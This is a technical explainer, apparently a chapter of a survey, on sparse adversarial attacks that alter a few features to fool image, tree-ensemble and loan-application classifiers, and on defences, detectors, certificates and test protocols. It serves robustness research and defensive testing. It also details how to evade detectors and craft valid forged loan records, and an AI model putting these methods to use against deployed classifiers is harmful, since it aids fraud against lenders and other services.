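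1. Subtract the estimate of e from y, compute the coefficients of the result and keep the s largest.
2. Subtract the estimate of x from y and keep the k largest differences as the new estimate of e.

A network then classifies the image rebuilt from the s coefficients. Bafna and colleagues train it on images compressed in the same way, which lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST digits and less than 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST clothing. Compression alone would not remove the attack, because one pixel with a huge value changes all the large coefficients.

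The waves and the corruption can be separated because a few waves always spread over many pixels, while the corruption affects only a few. Bafna and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered coefficient is at most a constant times √(k/d) times the total size of the coefficients left out, where d is the number of pixels. This bound holds however large the false values are, but the proof requires k to be below some constant times d/s.

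That constant is too small for the test images. The proof requires any mixture of 3s waves and 3k altered pixels to keep at least 90% of the length it would have if the two parts were at right angles. For digits, d = 784 and s = 40, so 3s = 120. The 120 waves that best match a single altered pixel contain at least 120/784, or 15%, of its energy, enough to shorten some mixtures by 22%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even one corrupted pixel. It does cover smoother data, such as a record of 10,000 sensor readings with three important waves, for which the proof works with up to six corrupted readings.

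The method still did well in experiments. The first attack in the table changed 30 pixels, and the second changed as many as it took to fool the network.

| Data and attack | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, as many as needed | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, as many as needed | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |

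In the last two rows, the researchers gave the repair step the exact number of changed pixels in each image, which a real defender would not know. More importantly, both attacks targeted the network without the repair step.

### Attacking the repair step

Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who designs the corruption to get past the repair. They thought it unclear how anyone would do this, because they believed the repair was not differentiable, which would prevent an attacker from using gradients to see how each pixel affects the answer. They also suggested starting the repair's estimates at random values to make the result unpredictable, but didn't test this.

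*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that every step was differentiable after all. The paper treats the repair and the network as one classifier and applies the second attack from the table to it. That attack uses gradients to find a harmful change, restores the pixels that contribute least, and tries again with the rest. The repair gave no measurable protection, as the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

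A random start would probably not have protected it. The same paper describes a standard way to attack randomised defences: optimising the attack over many random draws at once.

Sparse recovery is therefore a sound defence only where its theorem applies, as it does for the smooth sensor record, where the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. On images, the accuracy after repair reflected how poorly the old attacks worked against a repair step they were not designed for.

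### Purifying what several parties send

When several organisations hold different columns of data about the same people, each sends a central server numbers computed from its own columns, and a dishonest party can corrupt its whole contribution. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) describes CoPur, a defence that Liu and colleagues published for this setting in 2022. CoPur uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, to learn how honest contributions fit together. It then reconstructs the honest contributions, assuming that only a few parties' contributions are false. This applies the principle of the Fourier defence to parties instead of pixels, using a learned structure instead of waves.

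*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) first identifies suspect contributions. Its autoencoder learns to predict each party's contribution from any other single party's. At test time, the server uses each party's contribution to predict every other party's, and an error above a threshold counts as a vote against the party being predicted. The server discards any contribution that receives more votes than half the number of parties, rebuilds the full set from the rest and classifies the result. With the lender's four sources, a source is excluded only if all three others vote against it.

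This lowered the average success rate of attacks from 84.4% to 7.57%. But Cho and colleagues studied backdoor attackers, who had also planted a trigger during training. The trigger appeared beside one label in training and beside others at test time, and the autoencoder detects that mismatch. An attacker who sends values that fit the other parties' data, as in the nearly undetectable attack on shared records described earlier, would create much less of a mismatch to detect. The method also needs each party's data to predict the others' reasonably well.

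Dhasade and colleagues argue that purification alone fails against stronger attacks. The purification method CoPur works on raw scores, which have no upper limit, so a corrupt party can gain influence by sending larger numbers. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupt parties reversed their scores and multiplied them. Accuracy with CoPur fell almost to chance when the multiplier rose from 1 to 16, or when the number of corrupt parties rose from one to four.

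They propose that parties send probabilities instead. Each is between 0 and 1 and a party's probabilities add up to 1, which limits what a false answer can do. Their setting also differs from CoPur's in that every party has its own model and sees the whole input, and the attacker corrupts only the parties' answers. A false value in the input would reach all the models, and this defence would not remove it.

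### Why an accurate average can give the wrong label

The obvious way to combine probabilities is to average them and choose the label with the highest average. Trimmed averaging makes this more robust in the same way as the truncated sum described earlier. It drops the k highest and k lowest probabilities for each label before averaging the rest, where k is now the number of corrupt parties.

Trimming keeps the result close to the honest average, but Dhasade and colleagues show that even a small error can change the predicted label. Suppose three honest parties give three labels the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.47, 0.03). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the prediction is the first label. An estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is off by only 0.014 in straight-line distance, yet it changes the prediction to the second label.

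With 17 parties, four of them corrupt, the theorem guarantees that the label stays the same if its lead in the honest average is more than about 5.6 times the spread, which is the standard deviation of the parties' probabilities for the label on which they differ most. A lead of 0.6 is therefore guaranteed safe only if the spread is below about 0.11. In a plain vote among the same parties, a result of 13 to 4 would be safe however much their probabilities varied.

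Dhasade and colleagues then replace the simple average with a trained one. A small network transforms each party's answer, the server averages the results, and a second network turns the average into a label. Because an average ignores order, training only has to consider which parties are corrupt, not their order. For exactly four corrupt parties out of 17, this cuts the cases from 57,120 to 2,380. Training samples a few hundred sets of up to four corrupt parties. For each set, it uses gradients to find the most harmful false answers and adjusts the networks to withstand them. In use, the server takes a trimmed average between the two networks.

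The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, under the worst of five attacks by four of the 17 parties.

| Trained aggregator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 47.4% |
| With trimmed averaging | 67.0% |
| With adversarial training | 65.1% |
| With both | 68.0% |

Trimming alone provides nearly all the improvement. In the most harmful of these attacks on the full defence, the corrupt parties all assign probability 1 to the most likely wrong label.

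The researchers left the strongest attack, which uses gradients to optimise the false answers, out of the five because adversarial training had used the same attack and the comparison would have been unfair. With it included, the full defence's accuracy falls to 57.0% in the setting whose other results match the 68.0%. Accuracy is 49.6% in the setting the text names for this comparison, where the parties' training data differ more. The best simple averaging rule reached 54.8% and 44.9% in those settings, so the trained aggregator added 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with 22 on a set of news articles.

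### Detecting an attack by statistical test

Detecting that a single input is corrupted is often not much easier than repairing it, even though a detector only has to decide whether something is wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores change more than usual. The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks that could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

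*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* defeats this detector by changing the attacker's goal. Ordinary attacks either stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily flips the answer, or produce an unnaturally confident answer. The new attack picks a clean image of another class and alters the input until its scores match that image's. This reduced detection to 17%, and to 10% for a version of the detector with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, lower than the rate of false alarms on clean images. A sparse attacker can change fewer pixels but can change each one more, and nobody appears to have tested whether changing so few is enough to match the scores.

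A test on a batch of inputs can combine weak signs of corruption from many of them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of new inputs with a set of clean ones, using the outputs of the classifier's last internal layer. One measure compares how widely these outputs vary within each group. The other adds noise to every input and compares how the outputs change.

To decide whether a difference is too large, the test pools the two groups, reshuffles them many times and recomputes the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the new inputs are clean and come from the same distribution as the reference set, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

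Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD attacks that changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. It detected essentially every batch. But all the images in each batch were corrupted, and the attack was not designed to avoid the detector. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well USAD would detect an attacker who forges one loan application in a thousand, or who knows that the test is running.

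They tested both complications with attacks that change every pixel slightly. When an attacker tried to fool the classifier while keeping the test's measure low, USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten and every batch of 50. With the first measure alone, detection on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. Diluting the attack was more effective, as the table of detection rates shows.

| Share of batch attacked | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
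|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When 2% of inputs are attacked, the alarm rate is close to the 5% expected on clean batches. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the attacked share requires about four times as much data for the same detection rate. Adding new inputs helps only up to a point because the size of the reference set also limits the test. With n clean reference inputs and b new inputs, the effective sample size is nb/(n + b). For 100 reference images, this is 33 with a batch of 50 and 91 with a batch of 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100 for any batch size.

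The test also reacts to harmless changes. On a newer collection of similar photographs, the two measures flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches. An alarm means that the batch looks different from the reference set, but someone still has to find out why and which inputs are responsible. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the test as a monitor that triggers closer checks. It is useful for a service that an attacker must query thousands of times, but much less so for one where a single corrupted input can cause harm.

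### Learning from unlabelled inputs

A defender can also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs to find those whose labels the training data do not settle. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner labelled training data and a batch of test inputs that an attacker may have replaced with anything. The learner trains a classifier, then looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The researchers prove that, for classifier types of limited complexity, this method makes few errors on the inputs it accepts and refuses few ordinary inputs, even if the attacker knows everything about the method.

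The guarantee defines the correct label as the label of the input the classifier receives, which may differ from the label of the original input. Suppose the classifier has to be an income threshold, and the training data contain "no" for incomes up to 40 and "yes" for incomes from 60. Thresholds of 41 and 59 both fit, but they disagree about an income of 50, so the learner refuses to classify it. They agree about an income of 9,000, so the learner answers "yes". Goldwasser and colleagues count that as correct if "yes" is the right label for an income of 9,000. But if the attacker replaced a true income of 30 with 9,000, the applicant's real label is still "no", and the method has made an error that its guarantee doesn't cover.

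Other defences keep adjusting the classifier as unlabelled inputs arrive. This helps with drift that no attacker caused. For example, if every temperature sensor starts to read 2 degrees too high, subtracting the average of each batch removes the shift. But it also lets one input affect the others. In a batch of 50 with temperatures around 20 degrees, an attacker who changes one reading to 1,000 raises the average by about 20 degrees, which lowers the other 49 adjusted readings by the same amount. Subtracting the median instead would almost eliminate this effect.

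*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small share of malicious images in a batch can make an image classifier that adapts at test time mislabel unaltered images in the same batch. A related group of defences adapts to each input separately, for example by optimising the input before classifying it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found that none of those it tested was significantly better than a fixed classifier under careful attack, and that some were worse. A defender without labels can't check whether an adjustment has helped, so it is safer to keep the classifier fixed and use unlabelled inputs to decide when to investigate.

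### What a rejection costs

When attacks are rare, most of the inputs a detector flags will be genuine. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 20 are forged, and its detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine applications. It flags 18 forgeries and about 200 genuine applications. If a manual review costs $30, the lender spends about $360 for each forgery it catches. That is worth spending if a bad loan would lose the lender thousands of dollars, but not if the decision concerns a $50 purchase.

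The harm from rejecting an input also depends on what happens next. A hospital can repeat a suspicious blood test, and a lender can call an applicant's employer. Both steps provide new information that the attacker may not control. A vehicle that refuses to classify a road sign, however, still has to act within a second or so.

Some attackers want the system to refuse an input. Someone who can alter one field of a rival's application may only want to delay it, and an attacker who can make a safety system refuse its sensor readings may be able to halt a factory. Others use refusals to overload human reviewers before submitting the forgery they want accepted. If the lender's staff can review 300 applications a day and the attacker submits 5,000 suspicious ones, the lender has to let the queue grow, loosen the detector or approve applications without review. An attacker who sees which applications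 the detector stops can also change one field at a time until one gets through. Limiting repeated submissions and waiting before announcing every decision slow this down.

A defender can use certificates to decide when to refuse, without needing a detector. The defender answers only when the received input has a certificate of at least k, which guarantees, as explained earlier, that corrupting up to k features has not changed the answer. With 25 voters, two labels and k = 5, at least 18 voters must agree. An attacker who corrupts five features can turn a correct vote of 18 to 7 into 13 to 12 and force a refusal, even though a plain majority would still give the right answer. The defender is sure to answer under attack only if the original vote is at least 23 to 2. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal.

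A claim about a classifier that can refuse inputs needs to include the shares of inputs it classifies correctly, classifies wrongly and refuses, both with and without an attack. A vendor who reports only the error rate among accepted inputs could make a classifier that refuses everything look perfect, because it is never wrong.

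## Testing a defence by attacking it

The sparse recovery defence looked strong until researchers attacked the repair step and the network together. Any defence whose only evidence of robustness is that it survived attacks may fail in the same way. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound.

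The upper estimate can be far too high because an attack examines so few of the possible changes. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, before counting the colours each could take. An attack that runs for 10,000 steps tries at most 10,000 of these sets. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that a new attack sometimes left far fewer inputs correctly classified than established attacks did (*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*).

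### Searching for features and values

A sparse attack chooses which k features to change and what values to give them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes every such attack on images as a local search. The attack starts with k changed pixels, proposes a different set of pixels or different colours, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. A natural measure of progress is the score margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The network's answer is wrong once this margin falls below zero.

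Sparse-RS (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) needs only the network's scores. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, also given random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. On ImageNet photographs, changing 50 pixels raised the error of two standard networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. The best rival attack limited to 50 pixels reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, even with full access to the networks.

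Sparse-PGD (sparse projected gradient descent) keeps a score for each pixel and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it adjusts both the scores and the new colours using the network's gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every feature. If the chosen set stays the same for three steps without success, it draws new scores at random.

*Sparse-PGD* describes two versions of the attack. One updates the colours of only the k chosen pixels, which refines the current set. The other updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when the attack selects it later.

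Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all three. On a standard ImageNet network with 20 changed pixels, the three attacks run separately leave 42.7%, 23.9% and 20.0% of images correctly classified, but only 17.6% survive all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testers, recommends combining attacks input by input in this way.

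### Why a gradient misleads when one feature jumps

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change well, but a sparse attack usually pushes a pixel to the end of its range. Suppose a pixel has the value 0, and raising it by v changes the score margin by −0.4v + v², so the gradient at 0 is −0.4. If the attacker can raise the pixel by only 8/255, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.0125, and it falls by 0.0116. If the attacker raises the pixel to 1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.4, but the margin rises by 0.6.

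*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the prediction for one pixel is off by at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour values in the pixel and λ is the fastest rate at which the slope can change. In the example, C = 1 and λ = 2, so the error of 1 is the largest possible.

The errors are just as serious on real networks. On two ImageNet networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the gradient predicted that changing one of the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted effect would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. The change actually raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

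Sparse-PGD has no protection against such errors because it accepts every proposed move. Sparse-RS checks the result of each move first and rejects any that weakens the attack.

A simple model shows how much this check can help. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to an attacker, who can change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of those to be useful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every proposal succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, because it has to hit ten useful pixels at the same time by chance. A random search that accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it never swaps a useful pixel for a useless one and so can collect the useful pixels one at a time.

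### One attack in place of three

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to choose its proposals but checks their true effect before accepting them. Each step works as follows:

1. Drop some of the k changed pixels, mostly those that contribute least according to the gradient.
2. Add the same number of new pixels, favouring those with the largest predicted effect but giving the others a real chance.
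3. Set each new pixel's colour values to the ends of their ranges that the gradient's sign favours.
4. Run the network and keep the change only if the score margin has fallen. Otherwise, avoid proposing the same pixels again until another change succeeds.

On the four ImageNet networks trained against attacks, the gradient's ranking of pixels to drop had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true ranking, compared with only 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add. GRS therefore follows the first ranking closely and the second loosely. Checking each move had by far the largest effect on the results. When the researchers made GRS accept every proposal, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

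The researchers compared the attacks in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17. It was significantly stronger in eight and significantly weaker in one. If running the network takes one unit of computation and computing a gradient takes two more, each GRS step takes 3 units, compared with up to 7 for one step of all three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, GRS took about a quarter as long as Sparse-AutoAttack.

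The table gives accuracy under attack in seven of the settings, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions.

| Data, training and budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, k = 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, against L-infinity, k = 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
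| CIFAR-10, against L2, k = 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT, k = 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, k = 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, standard, k = 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, against L-infinity, k = 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack miss different images, so a tester should run both when possible. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS fooled the network on 455 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed, and Sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on 263 that GRS missed. Repeating an attack from a new random start also helps. With an earlier version of GRS, two runs of 10,000 steps beat one run of 23,000 in nine of the 13 settings.

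GRS needs gradients, so it can't test a tree ensemble or a remote service that returns only scores. Sparse-RS can test both.

### Networks that resist only the attack they trained on

Testing a defence with only one attack can make it look much stronger than it is. The sAT and sTRADES networks, which were trained on Sparse-PGD attacks, classified 75% to 84% of images correctly under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but only 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS. A tester who ran only Sparse-PGD would conclude that sAT withstands 20 changed pixels on about 75% of images, when the true figure is at most 32%.

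On these two networks, the pixels that the gradient ranks highest tend to be less useful to the attacker than the rest. Yet GRS did slightly better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The training made both networks more robust than the others in the comparison, but by much less than the Sparse-PGD results suggest.

*Sparse-PGD* reports an even larger gap for a network trained against PGD₀, an older attack that takes a gradient step and then cuts the change back to k pixels. With 20 changed pixels, the network's accuracy was 56.0% under PGD₀ and 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

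Random search can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On the last network in the table, Sparse-RS, a random search, left 40.3% of images correctly classified, while the gradient-based Sparse-PGD left 30.5%. When the gradient is informative, choosing at random among 50,176 pixels wastes many steps.

### Exact checks for trees

For some models, a tester can find the smallest successful attack instead of searching for a good one. In a single decision tree, each leaf corresponds to an allowed range for every feature. Wang and colleagues count how many of an input's features lie outside each leaf's ranges. The smallest count among leaves with a different label is the minimum number of features an attacker must change. An exact calculation is also quick for a sum of trees with one split each. The tester finds the most that changing each feature could lower the score, then adds up the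 k largest drops to get the worst case for k changed features.

Larger ensembles are harder because the same feature appears in many trees, and a value that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and the time may grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

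Ensembles of ordinary size can still be manageable. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the question into a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has one yes-or-no variable for each test in the trees, such as "is income below 30,000?", and one variable for each leaf. The constraints keep the answers consistent, so that an income below 30,000 also counts as below 40,000. They also select exactly one leaf per tree and require the total score to give the wrong label. Standard software then finds the solution that changes the fewest features.

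They used this method to test classifiers that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. Boosted trees and random forests had clean errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest of the seven models to fool. The researchers then trained new boosted trees on images with up to 28 changed pixels. This model was the most robust against sparse attacks, but small changes to many pixels fooled it more easily than they fooled the original boosted trees. Checking it was also so hard that the software had not finished after a day, so the researchers reported the best attack found in an hour, which is again only an upper estimate.

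When an exact check takes too long, a tester can compute a guaranteed lower limit on the number of changes. For L-infinity attacks, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer programme, and Wang and colleagues extend the method to sparse attacks. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead restricts the form of the ensemble during training so that exact checks are fast.

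Exact checks are also easy when single trees that share no features vote between two labels. The tester finds the smallest number of changes that flips each tree's vote, then adds up the smallest of these numbers until enough votes have flipped to change the result. If some trees need two or more changes, this may give a larger certificate than counting votes.

An exact check can also show that an attack failed because the model is robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble still detected more than 99% of altered network attacks. The search behind that figure tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could have missed a harmful value in between. A mixed-integer programme confirmed that the ensembles were robust within those ranges. The ranges limited how far each feature could move, so the result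 does not cover arbitrary changes to a few features.

### Exact checks for neural networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that finding the fewest features to change to flip a prediction is NP-complete for standard ReLU networks, even when every feature is binary. The same problem can be solved quickly for linear classifiers and single decision trees.

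The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which can be pictured as choosing the fewest towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town at one end or both. A small network can take one yes-or-no feature per town and answer "yes" only if the chosen towns cover every road. If the input starts with no towns chosen, the fewest flips that change the answer from "no" to "yes" pick out the smallest set of towns that covers every road. A fast way to find the fewest flips for any network would therefore also solve vertex cover, for which nobody knows a fast method. The vertex covers used earlier to find the limit of any defence were easy to compute only because every line in those graphs joined a "yes" input to a "no" input.

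Exhaustive testing is still possible in small cases. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no features and a budget of five, a tester can run a small network on all 79 million versions of an input. Images need a cleverer method, because each pixel can take many values and a 784-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) checks many sets of pixels at once. For example, four pixels numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and each pair lies inside at least one of the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. If no change to the three pixels in a group can alter the answer, no change to a pair inside that group can either, so three checks can replace six. If a check fails, the method splits that group into smaller ones.

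*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) improves on this. It first finds a linear function that never exceeds the score margin for any allowed change to the image. Subtracting the function's k largest possible drops, as in the earlier check for linear classifiers, gives a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. If the limit is positive, no attack can succeed. If not, the method splits the problem into cases, such as those in which at least two of the changed pixels come from a certain group. It computes a tighter limit for each case and gives the few cases it can't settle to an exact solver.

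The table shows how this combines with an attack on 100 test images for each of two small networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that classifies pictures of clothing.

| Changed pixels (k) | Digits, correct under attack | Digits, proved robust | Clothing, correct under attack | Clothing, proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 68 | 68 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 54 | 32 |
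| 6 | 46 | 29 | 47 | 4 |

At three pixels, the two estimates are equal, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 90% and 68%. At six pixels, the clothing network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 47%. Across all the networks, Deng and colleagues proved robustness for 99.8% of the images that had survived attack at three pixels, 87% at five and 57% at six. Most of these networks had fewer than 5,000 neurons, and the researchers allowed up to 30 minutes per image on a server with four powerful GPUs. On CIFAR-10 they tested only ten images with three changed pixels, whereas attacks on that dataset usually change 20.

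### A test protocol

Before testing, the defender should fix the budget and measure clean accuracy on held-out data. The tests then go from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. **Random corruption.** Replace k random features with random allowed values. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least 10,000 attempts per input. Count an input as correct only if it survives them all. This sets a baseline that any real attack should beat.
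2. **Several attacks.** Use at least one that follows gradients, if the model has them, and one that doesn't, including some that played no part in training. Try each attack first on an undefended model, where it should succeed. Confirm that every successful attack stays within the budget and uses allowed values. Increase the number of steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling.
3. **An adaptive attack.** Attack the complete system, including any step that repairs or rejects inputs. If the defence votes over fixed random groups, assume that the attacker knows the groups. If it draws new random numbers for each prediction, optimise the attack over many draws.
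4. **A sweep over k.** Measure accuracy from k = 0 up to well beyond the chosen budget. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that PGD₀ needs a separate run for each k, while the other attacks it compares give the whole curve in one run.
5. **Certificates or exact checks.** Compute these on the same inputs and report the result beside the lowest accuracy under attack, for each k.

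Several signs suggest that an attack has failed for reasons other than robustness.

| What the tester sees | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Random corruption does more harm than an attack | The attack has a bug or is stuck |
| Random search does far more harm than a gradient attack | The gradient is misleading |
| Accuracy hardly falls as k grows | The attack can't make use of the larger budget |
| Accuracy stays above zero when every feature can change | The attack is failing, unless the classifier always gives the same answer |
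| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean inputs | The classifier has learned to recognise the attack |
| More steps or new random starts keep lowering accuracy | The search needs to run for longer |
| Accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy | There is an error in the attack or the certificates |

The sweep would have revealed the problem with sAT even without a second attack. As k, the number of pixels the attacker could change, rose from 5 to 30, sAT's accuracy under Sparse-PGD fell only from 80% to 72%. Under Sparse-RS, it fell from 73% to 20%.

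*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) applies a similar list of checks, which Athalye and colleagues proposed, to attacks that change every feature slightly. On that list, it is a warning sign if any gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. For sparse attacks, however, a small difference is normal. Sparse-RS beat Sparse-PGD by about two percentage points on the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table, but by 40 points on sAT.

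## Testing on tables, where features obey rules

The attacks in the last section can give any pixel a new colour and still produce a valid image, but changing one column of a loan application can produce a record that couldn't exist, such as a customer with more open accounts than accounts in total. A lender can reject such a record before classifying it, so counting it as a successful attack overstates the danger. But if a test only discards impossible records, it can understate the danger, because a better attacker would look for possible ones.

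*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes four kinds of rule. The attacker cannot change some columns. Others have upper and lower limits. Every column has a type, such as a whole number or a category. Some columns must also agree with others; a total, for example, must equal the sum of its parts.

### One loan application

The table shows an invented application, loosely based on the records of Lending Club, a US lending platform.

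| Column | Value | Who supplies it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | Borrower | Above zero |
| Term | 36 months | Borrower | 36 or 60 months |
| Purpose | Car | Borrower | One of 12 categories |
| Annual income | $40,000 | Borrower | Above zero |
| Interest rate | 12% | Lender | Out of the borrower's reach |
| Monthly instalment | $332 | Lender's software | Follows from amount, rate and term |
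| Monthly debt payments | $1,000 | Credit bureau | Out of the borrower's reach |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30% | Lender's software | Debt payments divided by monthly income |
| Open accounts | 6 | Credit bureau | No more than total accounts |
| Total accounts | 14 | Credit bureau | Out of the borrower's reach |

If the borrower claims to earn $80,000, the software lowers the debt-to-income ratio to 15%, so one lie changes two columns. Asking for 60 months instead of 36 also changes two, because the instalment falls to $222. The formula is

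instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counts loan amount, term, income and purpose among the fields a borrower can influence. But a borrower who asks for a smaller loan gets a smaller loan, which may be easier to repay, so the correct label may change too. Of these four fields, a borrower can misstate only income and purpose without changing the loan itself.

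Without rules, an attacker who can change up to three columns could choose any of 175 sets of columns. This borrower can falsify only three of these sets: the purpose, the income with its ratio, or all three columns together. The lender can test almost every possible lie, because 12 purposes and incomes up to $300,000 in steps of $1,000 give only 3,600 versions of each application to classify.

A test can also limit the total effort spent on lies, as in the earlier example of the lender's four sources. Here, stating a false loan purpose takes no effort, while claiming a false income may require a forged payslip.

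### How an attack keeps a record valid

CAPGD, the gradient attack that Simonetto and colleagues introduced, repeats three steps:

1. Use the gradient to move the record towards a wrong answer, with a penalty for every broken rule.
2. Shrink the change if it exceeds a distance limit.
3. Recalculate any column that follows from a formula, such as the instalment.

The last step repairs only broken formulas. For other relations, such as the requirement that open accounts not exceed total accounts, CAPGD relies on the penalty, and any record that still breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

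The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then a slower search called MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that fool the classifier, stay close to the original and break few rules.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five types of neural network and four tables. On loan applications, it cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0% and the most robust network's from 66.4% to 53.6%. These figures cover only the applications that should be refused, the class that attackers want to escape, so a classifier that refused every application would score 100%.

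Rules can make a classifier look safe by blocking a weak attack. On a table of network traffic with 360 relations between columns, CAPGD did not fool any of the five networks on a single record. CAA with 100 rounds of search left one network at 94.0% accuracy, but that network's accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two other networks withstood the longer search.

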